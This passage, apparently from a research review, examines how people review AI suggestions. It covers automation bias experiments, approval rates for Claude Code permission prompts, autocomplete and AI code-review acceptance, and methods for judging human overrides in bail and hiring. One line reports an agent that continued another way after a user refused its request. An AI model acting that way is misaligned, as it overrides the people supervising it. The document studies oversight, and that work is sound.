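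The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. Students in the batch group could accept all the suggestions, reject all of them or accept some. A second group decided on each suggestion separately, and a third did the same but had to write a brief reason for every decision. All three groups saw a notice that AI can make mistakes.

| | Batch | Item by item | Item by item with reasons |
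|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 65 | 64 |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 32.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | not measured | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | not measured | 81% | 86% |
| Overall rejection rate | not measured | 27% | 36.5% |

A software bug prevented students in the batch group who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion. Their first choice of all, some or none is still valid, but there is no way to tell how many flawed suggestions they would have caught.

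Splitting one decision into eight made almost no difference to how many students accepted everything, which suggests that item-by-item review is not automatically more careful than an "accept all" button. But the groups were small, and splitting the decision could plausibly raise or lower the share of students who accept everything by 15 percentage points or more. Students who gave reasons were less likely to accept everything, though this difference was only borderline significant.

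The evidence that giving reasons helped students catch flaws is stronger. Acceptance fell for all four flawed suggestions, while the small rise for sound suggestions could be chance. The rejection rates in the table can be calculated from the acceptance rates because exactly half of the suggestions were flawed. Students who gave reasons rejected 59% of flawed suggestions instead of 35%, and 14% of sound ones instead of 19%. Their overall rejection rate rose by almost ten points. In this case the higher rate did reflect better review, since their d′, which measures how well they told flawed suggestions from sound ones, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3.

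The same improvement could lower the rejection rate if the AI were better. If only 5% of suggestions were flawed and students behaved as they did here, those who decided without giving reasons would reject about 20% of all suggestions, and those who gave reasons about 16%. Giving reasons would lower the rejection rate whenever fewer than about 17% of suggestions were flawed, because the drop in wrong rejections would then be larger than the number of extra errors caught. A manager who saw only the rejection rates might conclude that giving reasons had made people less careful.

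The typing requirement in the emissions task and the written reasons in this experiment both added work, but they affected missed errors differently. Beck and colleagues added work only when someone rejected a suggestion, which made accepting the easier choice. Students in this experiment had to give reasons for accepting too, so they could not avoid writing by accepting everything. They could still keep their reasons very short, and those who accepted all eight suggestions often did.

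### What the written reasons revealed

Many students wrote little more than "worth adding" or "it's reasonable" when they accepted a flawed suggestion. Others relied on a general rule, such as "extra evidence is always good", without asking whether the suggested evidence was real or relevant.

Some students also rejected flawed suggestions for poor reasons. Only 14 of those who rejected the suggestion with the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Another common objection was that the theory contradicted their own argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 students gave no other reason. In a log of decisions, these 18 would appear to have caught the error. By the same reasoning, a student might reject a genuine study because it supports the other side.

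Tao and colleagues point out that written reasons help people apply what they already know but don't teach them anything new. Students who caught the invented theory often already knew something about learning theory. Similarly, people in the emissions task caught most wrong digits but few errors that required understanding the rules. A prompt such as "Have you checked that this source exists?" might help more than a blank box, but the experiment did not include one.

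The experiment also leaves some doubt about why asking for reasons worked. Writing takes time, and a request for reasons may hint that some suggestions are bad. If the hint had made students generally more suspicious, they would probably have rejected more of the sound suggestions too, but they didn't. The extra time is harder to rule out as an explanation. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without reasons and five with them.

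With those three extra minutes, students caught on average about one more of the four flawed suggestions each of them saw. If only 5% of suggestions were flawed, catching one more would take about half an hour of extra work. That may be reasonable for a published paper or a legal document, but probably not for routine corrections to an email. The students also wrote reasons in only one session. People who have to write hundreds might start pasting in the same sentence, as some students did after a few suggestions.

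### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who form their own opinion first should be harder for an AI to mislead. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Half of each group gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer with the photograph, made a decision, and reconsidered it after the answer disappeared from the screen.

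When the AI was wrong, people in both groups did worse if they had seen its answer first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that physicians deferred to the AI especially strongly when its answer came first with an explanation written by a language model.

Judging first had no such benefit in the heart-sound trial, perhaps because the researchers had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate. That trial was also much smaller.

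Some earlier research supports giving the AI's advice first. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite work on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but barely helped afterwards. This is compatible with the results of Xu and colleagues, because people who have already made up their minds may pay less attention to any advice, which protects them from wrong advice but also reduces the benefit of right advice. If, for example, having reviewers judge first prevented a ten-point loss of accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong but gave up a three-point gain where it is right, it would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong in more than 23% of cases.

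Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion also takes away much of the time the AI was supposed to save. A reviewer who must first find every emissions figure by hand gains little from the suggestion. The method makes more sense for tasks such as reading an image, where forming an opinion takes little longer than checking the AI's.

A milder version is to show the AI's answer only when the person asks for it. According to Tao and colleagues, Buçinca and others found in 2021 that this kind of obstacle made people more critical of AI suggestions. Optional access also affects how to read Qazi's first trial, because physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT and only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians as a group correctly diagnosed about 62% of the cases with planted errors. If those who ignored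 ChatGPT were right 90% of the time, those who consulted it were right only about half the time.

### Explanations from a language model

An explanation could help a reviewer notice that the AI's reasoning is wrong, or make a wrong answer more convincing. Xu and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the AI's answer. The simplest showed only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. The others added a heat map of the important parts of the photograph, a set of similar photographs, or an explanation written by a language model.

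Members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI classified ten of the photographs correctly. Participants' accuracy was 69.7% without the AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed under each method.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
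|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. A layperson could look at the photograph, see some asymmetry and feel reassured that the AI was right.

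Although the written explanations led people to catch fewer errors, they gave the best overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would give better accuracy than the diagnosis alone for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. But most of the overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and people did not become much better at finding cancer.

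The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition themselves. They benefited most when given only the diagnosis. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that written explanations improved their accuracy the least and that wrong explanations did not mislead them. Columbia DBMI reports that medical students given the same task deferred more to wrong advice than experienced physicians did.

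This resilience may be less impressive than it sounds, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI. If the cases the AI got wrong were about as difficult as the others, wrong advice could lower the physicians' accuracy on them by at most 11.5 points. Even physicians who followed the AI on all of them would lose little, because they would probably have been wrong anyway.

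### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Spitzer and colleagues found that explanations helped in at least one format. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or its answer with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The improvements from the plain answer (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

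Spitzer and colleagues attribute the result to radiologists being able to check the reasoning and reject it where it was wrong. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five possibilities. When the AI's answer was wrong, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning followed it about 30% of the time and those with the plain answer followed it 25% to 31% of the time, so the reasoning gave no clear advantage over the plain answer in catching errors. Radiologists with the list followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because they assumed the five possibilities covered everything worth considering.

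The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of the cases right, compared with 75% for the plain answer and 65% for the first item on the list. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version therefore had better advice as well as a different explanation. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but there was no significant benefit in the cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong. The step-by-step answer was wrong in only four cases, so the results for wrong advice depend heavily on those four.

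The two studies had different results on whether experts benefit from explanations, perhaps partly because the explanations came from different sources. In the skin study, one AI made the diagnosis and a separate language model then wrote a justification for it, which would sound reasonable even if the diagnosis was wrong. GPT-4 gave the radiologists the reasoning that led to its own diagnosis. A mistake in that reasoning might be easier to spot, although a language model can also generate plausible reasons for an answer it reached in some other way.

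It probably matters even more whether the reader can check the explanation. Students in the court study could check the assistant's quotations without any legal experience. A sentence about a mole's border is useful to a dermatologist, but a layperson may have no way to judge it.

### Saying whether the suggestion came from an AI or a person

If people trust machines too much, they might check the same suggestion more carefully when they think a colleague made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI. The mark was always wrong, either too harsh for work that deserved 8 or too lenient for work that deserved 2. Teachers could easily work out the fair mark from a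 list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

| Mark of 5 out of 10 | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the remaining error was 0.30 points (22%) larger with the AI label. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

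This comparison, which Qazi's trial lacked, shows some automation bias in the strict sense, at least for harsh marks. But teachers left much of the error in place even when they thought it came from a colleague. The AI label accounted for less than a fifth of the error that remained under it, so most of that error would remain even if teachers treated an AI exactly like a colleague.

The effect seemed larger among teachers who were younger, more educated or more confident with technology, although some of these group differences could be due to chance. Similarly, in the emissions task, people who favoured AI missed more of its errors. Goulas and colleagues think teachers are reluctant to overrule a harsh AI because it seems competent. That explanation is uncertain because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and because teachers on average rated the AI's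 ability below a colleague's, even when the mark was harsh.

### Sending people only part of the work

Another approach is to ask people about fewer things, rather than try to improve their attention to every suggestion as the earlier remedies do. Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Language models scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. The researchers then asked which aspects a person should also score to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

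One might expect a person to be most useful wherever people and the AI disagree most. Tan and colleagues show that this is a poor rule. If the AI always scores clarity too generously but ranks the papers as people would, a simple subtraction corrects it. A person is more useful on an aspect where the AI gives almost every paper the same score and people's scores vary widely. Under a simple linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

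β² · V

where V is the variation in people's scores that the AI's scores cannot predict, and β measures how strongly that unpredicted variation is related to the paper's final score. If either is close to zero, asking a person is a waste of time.

The predictions were almost as accurate with human scores on three well-chosen aspects as with human scores on all ten. The average error differed by 0.013 points on a ten-point scale. Choosing aspects by how much people and the AI disagreed gave substantially worse predictions.

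No reviewer worked under this system. A language model extracted the human scores from existing reviews, and Tan and colleagues say this probably makes the predictions look too accurate. The best three aspects were also the same for every paper. The result is therefore evidence for dividing a task sensibly between people and an AI, but it does not show that an AI can identify which of its own answers are wrong.

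A system that sends only doubtful suggestions to a person depends on that ability. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong and that the most doubtful 100 include 30 of them. Almost a third of the suggestions the reviewer sees will then be wrong, which should help them stay alert. If they catch 80% of those errors, they stop 24 of the 50 while reviewing only a tenth of the suggestions. Someone who reviewed all 1,000 would have to catch 48% of the errors to do as well, and the tired testers in the Claude Code experiment caught a far smaller share.

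But the other 20 errors, about which the AI was confident, take effect without anyone seeing them. The doubtful suggestions may also be hard for people to judge. If they resemble the rule-breaking figures in the emissions task, which participants rejected only 31% of the time, the reviewer will stop about nine errors instead of 24. Sending doubtful cases to a person helps most when that person knows something the AI does not.

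### Test images at airports

Airport security makes threats more frequent for screeners by planting fake ones. In a method called threat image projection, software can add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener decides whether to flag the bag, and the software then reveals that the weapon was a test. This measures the screener's catch rate and gives them practice with objects they might otherwise rarely see.

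Wolfe and others tried bursts of frequent targets, and their results suggest that planting wrong suggestions can help reviewers catch errors. The bursts also led to more false reports, so an organisation that plants wrong suggestions should track how often reviewers reject sound ones.

The feedback may matter as much as the extra errors. In most office work, a reviewer who accepts a wrong figure never hears about it, so they can't learn which kinds of error they miss. Test cases can provide this feedback within seconds, but only for errors that the organisation already knows how to create. A reviewer could become very good at spotting planted digit errors and still miss most of the figures that break the rules.

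## Acceptance and rejection rates in deployed systems

Few organisations test their reviewers by planting errors in the suggestions they review. Most have only a log of which suggestions people accepted and rejected. The rejection rates that companies and researchers have published from such logs range from 3% to more than 80%.

### Commands and plans in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 3%. In March, it had reported an approval rate of 93%. When Claude shows users a plan for a whole task and waits for their approval before starting, they reject 39% of plans.

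Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules allow any shell command, and many more allow any code in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. About 62% of users had at least once switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

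The 97% approval rate covers only the commands that users were asked about. If a quarter of 1,000 commands run with the checks off and users' rules automatically approve half of the rest, users see 375 prompts and reject about 11, or roughly 1% of all the commands.

People write rules to automatically approve commands they are tired of approving, so the prompts that remain should be the more doubtful ones. If rules removed half of all prompts, and users would have approved all of those, a rejection rate of 3% would become 6%. Yet the reported rate fell from 7% to 3% in five months while such rules were becoming more common. Anthropic does not explain the fall. Claude may have proposed fewer unwanted commands, users may have paid less attention, or the mix of users may have changed.

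### Two readings of the 3%

Anthropic thinks that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click by reflex. The rate alone can't show how many approvals are reflexive. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of prompts. Real users reject 30 prompts in 1,000, and at most one of those 30 can be for the dangerous command. They must reject the rest for other reasons, such as a harmless command not being what they wanted. On that assumption, the rejection rate would stay close to 3% whether users caught every dangerous command or none.

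Other studies provide evidence that people click without reading. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of a new permission system, only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample was tiny and was recruited through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving because of habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than because they trust the agent more.

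Some users may also read an approval prompt and still be unable to tell what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so reading the prompt more carefully would not help.

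Anthropic could test these explanations by running its automated checker over commands that users approved by hand. Experts could then examine the commands it flags and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many dangerous ones got through. Anthropic could also compare rejection rates for different kinds of command. Users who read the prompts should reject a command that deletes a folder far more often than one that runs tests, while users who click by reflex should reject both about equally often. Response times would also help, because someone who approves a three-line command in half a second has not read it. A slow response proves little, since the user may have been doing something else.

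Users probably do look harder at plans than at commands, as Anthropic infers from the 39% rejection rate for plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews approval designs and reports that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while most prompts for single commands show only the raw command. But the rate could also reflect the number of steps in a plan, since a user who dislikes one step may reject the whole plan. If users objected to 3% of steps, independently of one another, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps without looking any harder at each step. Users can also reject a plan to ask for changes, which wastes little effort because the work hasn't started.

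### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, looked at how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

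Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise Claude. New users approve each action, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from being "in the loop" to "on the loop".

A person who reviews a smaller share of actions may therefore oversee the agent just as well, provided someone can still stop or undo its mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job of 1,000 actions would include about eight irreversible ones. A user could approve those in advance and check the rest in the finished work, and could in principle prevent or reverse every error. Someone who clicked through all 1,000 prompts as the testers did would stop about one dangerous command in seven. The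 first method works only if the user examines the finished work and the software can tell beforehand which actions are irreversible.

People may also intervene less because they have less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it looks. Some of it may occur because users who have switched off the prompts can object during a turn only by interrupting. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because if experience changed only how often people used automatic approval, they would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with it and 1% without it to produce the rise from 5% to 9%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more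 human input. People who reach 750 sessions are also enthusiasts, who may have behaved differently from the start.

Users may also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally.

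Independent records suggest that most objections come after the agent's turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back after about 46%, for example by correcting the result or reporting that it didn't work. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. A log of permission prompts would contain none of these later objections. These developers were early adopters who worked in public, so they may have been more attentive than most.

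### Autocomplete

A permission prompt pauses the work until the user answers. Autocomplete shows suggested code in grey, and the programmer can dismiss it by continuing to type.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied an early version of GitHub Copilot using two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Copilot showed them 168,807 suggestions, and the paper gives an acceptance rate of 21.4%, although its count of 33,523 acceptances works out at 19.9%. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), by de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues at the software company JetBrains, reports acceptance rates of 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 31% for JetBrains' current product. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) reports that developers at the company ZoomInfo accepted about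 a third of Copilot's suggestions.

The acceptance rates are fairly close, even though language models improved greatly over these years. The comparison is rough because the products and programmers differ, but it suggests that the rate depends heavily on factors besides model quality, such as how often the software offers a suggestion and how much code each suggestion contains.

### Code review by AI and by people

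An AI can also review code that someone else has written and suggest changes. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared such suggestions with those of human reviewers in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. The study counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit to the same line was closer to the suggestion than to the original code and stayed in the final version.

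Developers adopted almost as many suggestions from people (about 14,500) as from AI reviewers (about 14,600), because the AI reviewers made many more. But the developers also had to read or ignore about 73,400 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt, compared with 11,200 from people.

Some of the gap reflects poor suggestions. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had replied to but not adopted. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary or someone had already dealt with the problem. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, and in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it, but no matching change appeared. The AI may therefore have pointed out a real problem in up to 35% of these unadopted suggestions.

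Those reasons may not apply to the suggestions that developers ignored without replying. Between 85% and 87% of the reviews that an AI started got no reply. It is also easier to ignore a program than a colleague, who may ask about the suggestion or refuse to approve the code. Someone has to check the rejected suggestions to find out how many of the rejections were right, as with doctors' overrides of drug alerts.

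### What counts as a rejection

| What the person decides on | What happens if they do nothing | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A command in Claude Code | The agent waits | 97% |
| A plan in Claude Code | The agent waits | 61% |
| JetBrains autocomplete | The suggestion disappears | 31% |
| A human reviewer's suggestion | The code stays as it is | 56.5% |
| An AI reviewer's suggestion | The code stays as it is | 16.6% |

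These rates differ partly because the systems have different defaults. A Claude Code user has to approve the command to continue, while a programmer can reject a suggestion from autocomplete or an AI reviewer by ignoring it.

A rejection may therefore reflect no judgment of the suggestion, because continuing to type counts as rejecting an autocomplete suggestion whether the programmer disliked it or never looked at it. de Moor and colleagues separately count explicit cancellations, such as pressing the escape key. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared. A statistical model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time without these labels and 84% with them, so acceptance depended heavily on what the programmer was doing. Habit also matters. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*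 (2026) reports that developers who accepted a larger share of suggestions in the past tend to be more likely to accept new ones.

Acceptance is not always final either. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into a commit, a saved version of the project. People deleted 29.8%, agents overwrote 8.1%, and people rewrote the rest. Where agents wrote almost all the code in a commit, 65.0% of their output survived, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher survival rate could be due to better code or less scrutiny. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the almost fully AI-written commits and 0.15 in the shared ones. That makes less scrutiny the more likely explanation, unless the two groups of commits were for very different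 kinds of software.

Most logs also record a single decision for each suggestion, however long it is. If an AI proposes five lines and one is wrong, a programmer might accept 80% of the lines when shown them one at a time but 0% when rejecting them as a block. A company that trains its software to get more suggestions accepted therefore has a reason to break them into pieces. Mozannar and colleagues tested this with correct solutions to 164 programming problems, using a model of programmers' behaviour to select how much of each solution to show. When some of the code was already on the screen, the model selected a fifth of the solution or less for over 60 problems, and only the first token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) for at least 40.

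Acceptance rates also exclude suggestions that are never shown. JetBrains shows only 31% of the completions it generates, so programmers accept a little under 10% of the total. In the company's tests, filtering out more of the doubtful completions raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but the share of code that came from autocomplete did not rise and may have fallen.

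Mozannar and colleagues calculated that a filter would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in their Copilot data, and that programmers would have rejected 91.3% of those. The researchers estimated that the acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 45.6%, but expected this estimate to be too high. Their other figures give a rate of about 38%. Without the filter, programmers would accept 225 of every 1,000 suggestions. The filter would hide 529, including 46 that they would have accepted, so they would accept 179 of the remaining 471. The acceptance rate would rise, but programmers would lose about a fifth of the suggestions they would have accepted.

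Permission logs are similarly incomplete. One click on "don't ask again" is recorded as a single approval, although it may let hundreds of later commands run unseen. A refusal may also fail to stop the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued another way.

### Heavy rejection while setting up a system

A high rejection rate can be useful when the reviewers can also change the system. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the heat that buildings, traffic and people release in cities. The researchers used a language model to extract findings from 577 papers. A web page showed each paper beside the extracted information, and the researchers endorsed, modified or rejected each section of that information. Of their 959 decisions, 627 (65%) were "modify" or "reject".

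The team used these decisions to rewrite the model's instructions, so that each correction could apply to every paper. For example, a reviewer noticed that the model was taking values for how much released heat warms a city from papers that had measured only the overall effect of urbanisation. The team wrote criteria for which values to accept and added them to the instructions for later extractions. Reviewers also found that the extraction form did not distinguish a paper's own heat estimates from figures copied from elsewhere, so the team added a field for this.

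The 65% figure combines small corrections with outright rejections, and it includes decisions made under different versions of the instructions. The researchers' idea of valid evidence also changed as they worked, so they could later reject an answer that had followed the instructions correctly. For these reasons, the figure is not the model's error rate. To find out whether rewriting the instructions worked, the team would need the rejection rate for each version, measured on similar papers and by the same standard.

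Li and colleagues did estimate errors directly for an earlier step, in which the model excluded 2,343 papers as irrelevant. They checked a random sample of 150. None of the 90 sampled papers that the model had excluded with high confidence was relevant, which puts the likely error rate in that group below about 4%. None of the 60 sampled medium-confidence exclusions was relevant either, but nine looked doubtful enough to need a closer check. The team therefore checked all the remaining medium-confidence exclusions and found 12 papers that belonged in the review.

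## Studies that check whether rejections were right

The researchers who reviewed papers on urban heat could check what their model had excluded, because the papers were still available. Most rejections are harder to check. If a judge jails a defendant whom a risk score rated as safe, no one can find out whether the defendant would have missed a court date. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because people's decisions select which cases get an outcome, or "label".

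A study's result can depend on what it assumes about outcomes nobody observed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 98%, assuming every defendant they jailed would have behaved well if released, to zero, assuming every one would have misbehaved. Leaving out the jailed defendants doesn't solve the problem, because the judges presumably jailed people who looked riskier to them than those they released.

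### Comparing people who overrule more and less often

One way around the problem is to compare people who face similar cases but overrule the machine to different degrees. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) does this with 15 companies that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants fill in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rates them green, yellow or red. Managers see the rating but can hire whomever they prefer. How long workers stay matters a great deal to the companies, because they pay for the first weeks of training and the median worker leaves after 99 days. After a location adopted this test, new workers stayed about 25% longer.

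The researchers count an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired only the lower-rated one, with green rated highest, then yellow, then red. They divide the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with those applicants. Suppose 10 green and 5 yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The manager passed over seven greens for that yellow, which makes seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 40, so the exception rate is 17.5%. The average in the study was 22%.

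Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired workers who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% less time in the job. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something that the test didn't, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The benefit of the test also shrank where managers often ignored it, from about 26% at a location with an average exception rate to about 9% at a location one standard deviation above that.

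This comparison still leaves out the applicants whom managers turned down. Hoffman and colleagues partly filled the gap by studying people whom a manager passed over one month and the company hired later. These greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, although that estimate is too noisy to rely on. The result was clearer when managers had hired a red applicant first, as the greens they passed over stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows 12% longer. The passed-over applicants who were eventually hired may have been better than those who never were, which would make the test look more accurate than it was.

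The records also show hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had turned down the job would appear to have overruled the test. The results held when the researchers used only groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely to happen. They also checked whether managers were giving up some loyalty to get faster workers, and found no sign of it among the quarter of hires with a record of output per hour. So the average exception was probably a mistake, at least in simple jobs of this kind, though some managers may have had good reasons for some of theirs.

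The bail study handles the missing outcomes better. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again before the case ends, and recommends release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Because the algorithm recommends release for most people, slightly more than half of the overrides were detentions, which leave no outcome to check.

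Angelova and colleagues therefore needed to estimate how many defendants would have misbehaved if the algorithm had made the decisions. The court assigns cases to judges roughly at random within a shift, so every judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low risk score, and the misconduct rate among the people they release must be close to the true rate for the whole low-risk group. For each group, the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates among the people they released, fitted a straight line and read off the value at 100% release. They estimated that about 13.8% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing would have misbehaved if released, compared with 14.7% of all defendants.

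They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If judge j releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

Δ = Mⱼ − Mₐ

Here Mⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and Mₐ is the estimated rate among those the algorithm would have released. The release rates are kept equal because otherwise a strict judge could look skilled just by releasing fewer people. In signal detection terms, the method holds the threshold fixed and measures ability.

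About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The 69% figure is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges.

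A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Of the people judges released, 15.9% misbehaved, slightly more than the 14.7% expected if the city had released everybody. The margin of error on the 14.7% is about two points either way, so the difference is too small to conclude that the judges jailed the safer defendants. But there is no sign that jailing 17% of all defendants lowered the misconduct rate among the rest.

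The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This doesn't seem to be luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well (the correlation was 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise). The better judges were no more or less likely to overrule the algorithm than the others, so override rates could not have identified them. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree didn't predict performance either. The only characteristic that did was a past career in law enforcement, which made a judge less likely to be among the better ones.

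These results assume that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city limits them to that aim, and the findings hardly changed when the researchers counted only new arrests, counted only violent ones, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. A judge might still have released a single parent out of sympathy, which the researchers would have counted as poor prediction. The algorithm was not especially good. It adds up points for factors such as age and past convictions, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95% when the researchers used a more sophisticated one.

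### Finding out later what the machine should have suggested

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault let researchers check rejections in another way. People there call a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have had a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. A high enough score marks the call for "mandatory" investigation, although a screener can still drop it with a supervisor's approval.

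For over a year, the database sometimes wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Every call has a recalculated score, whether or not the county investigated the call, so this comparison does not depend on a later outcome.

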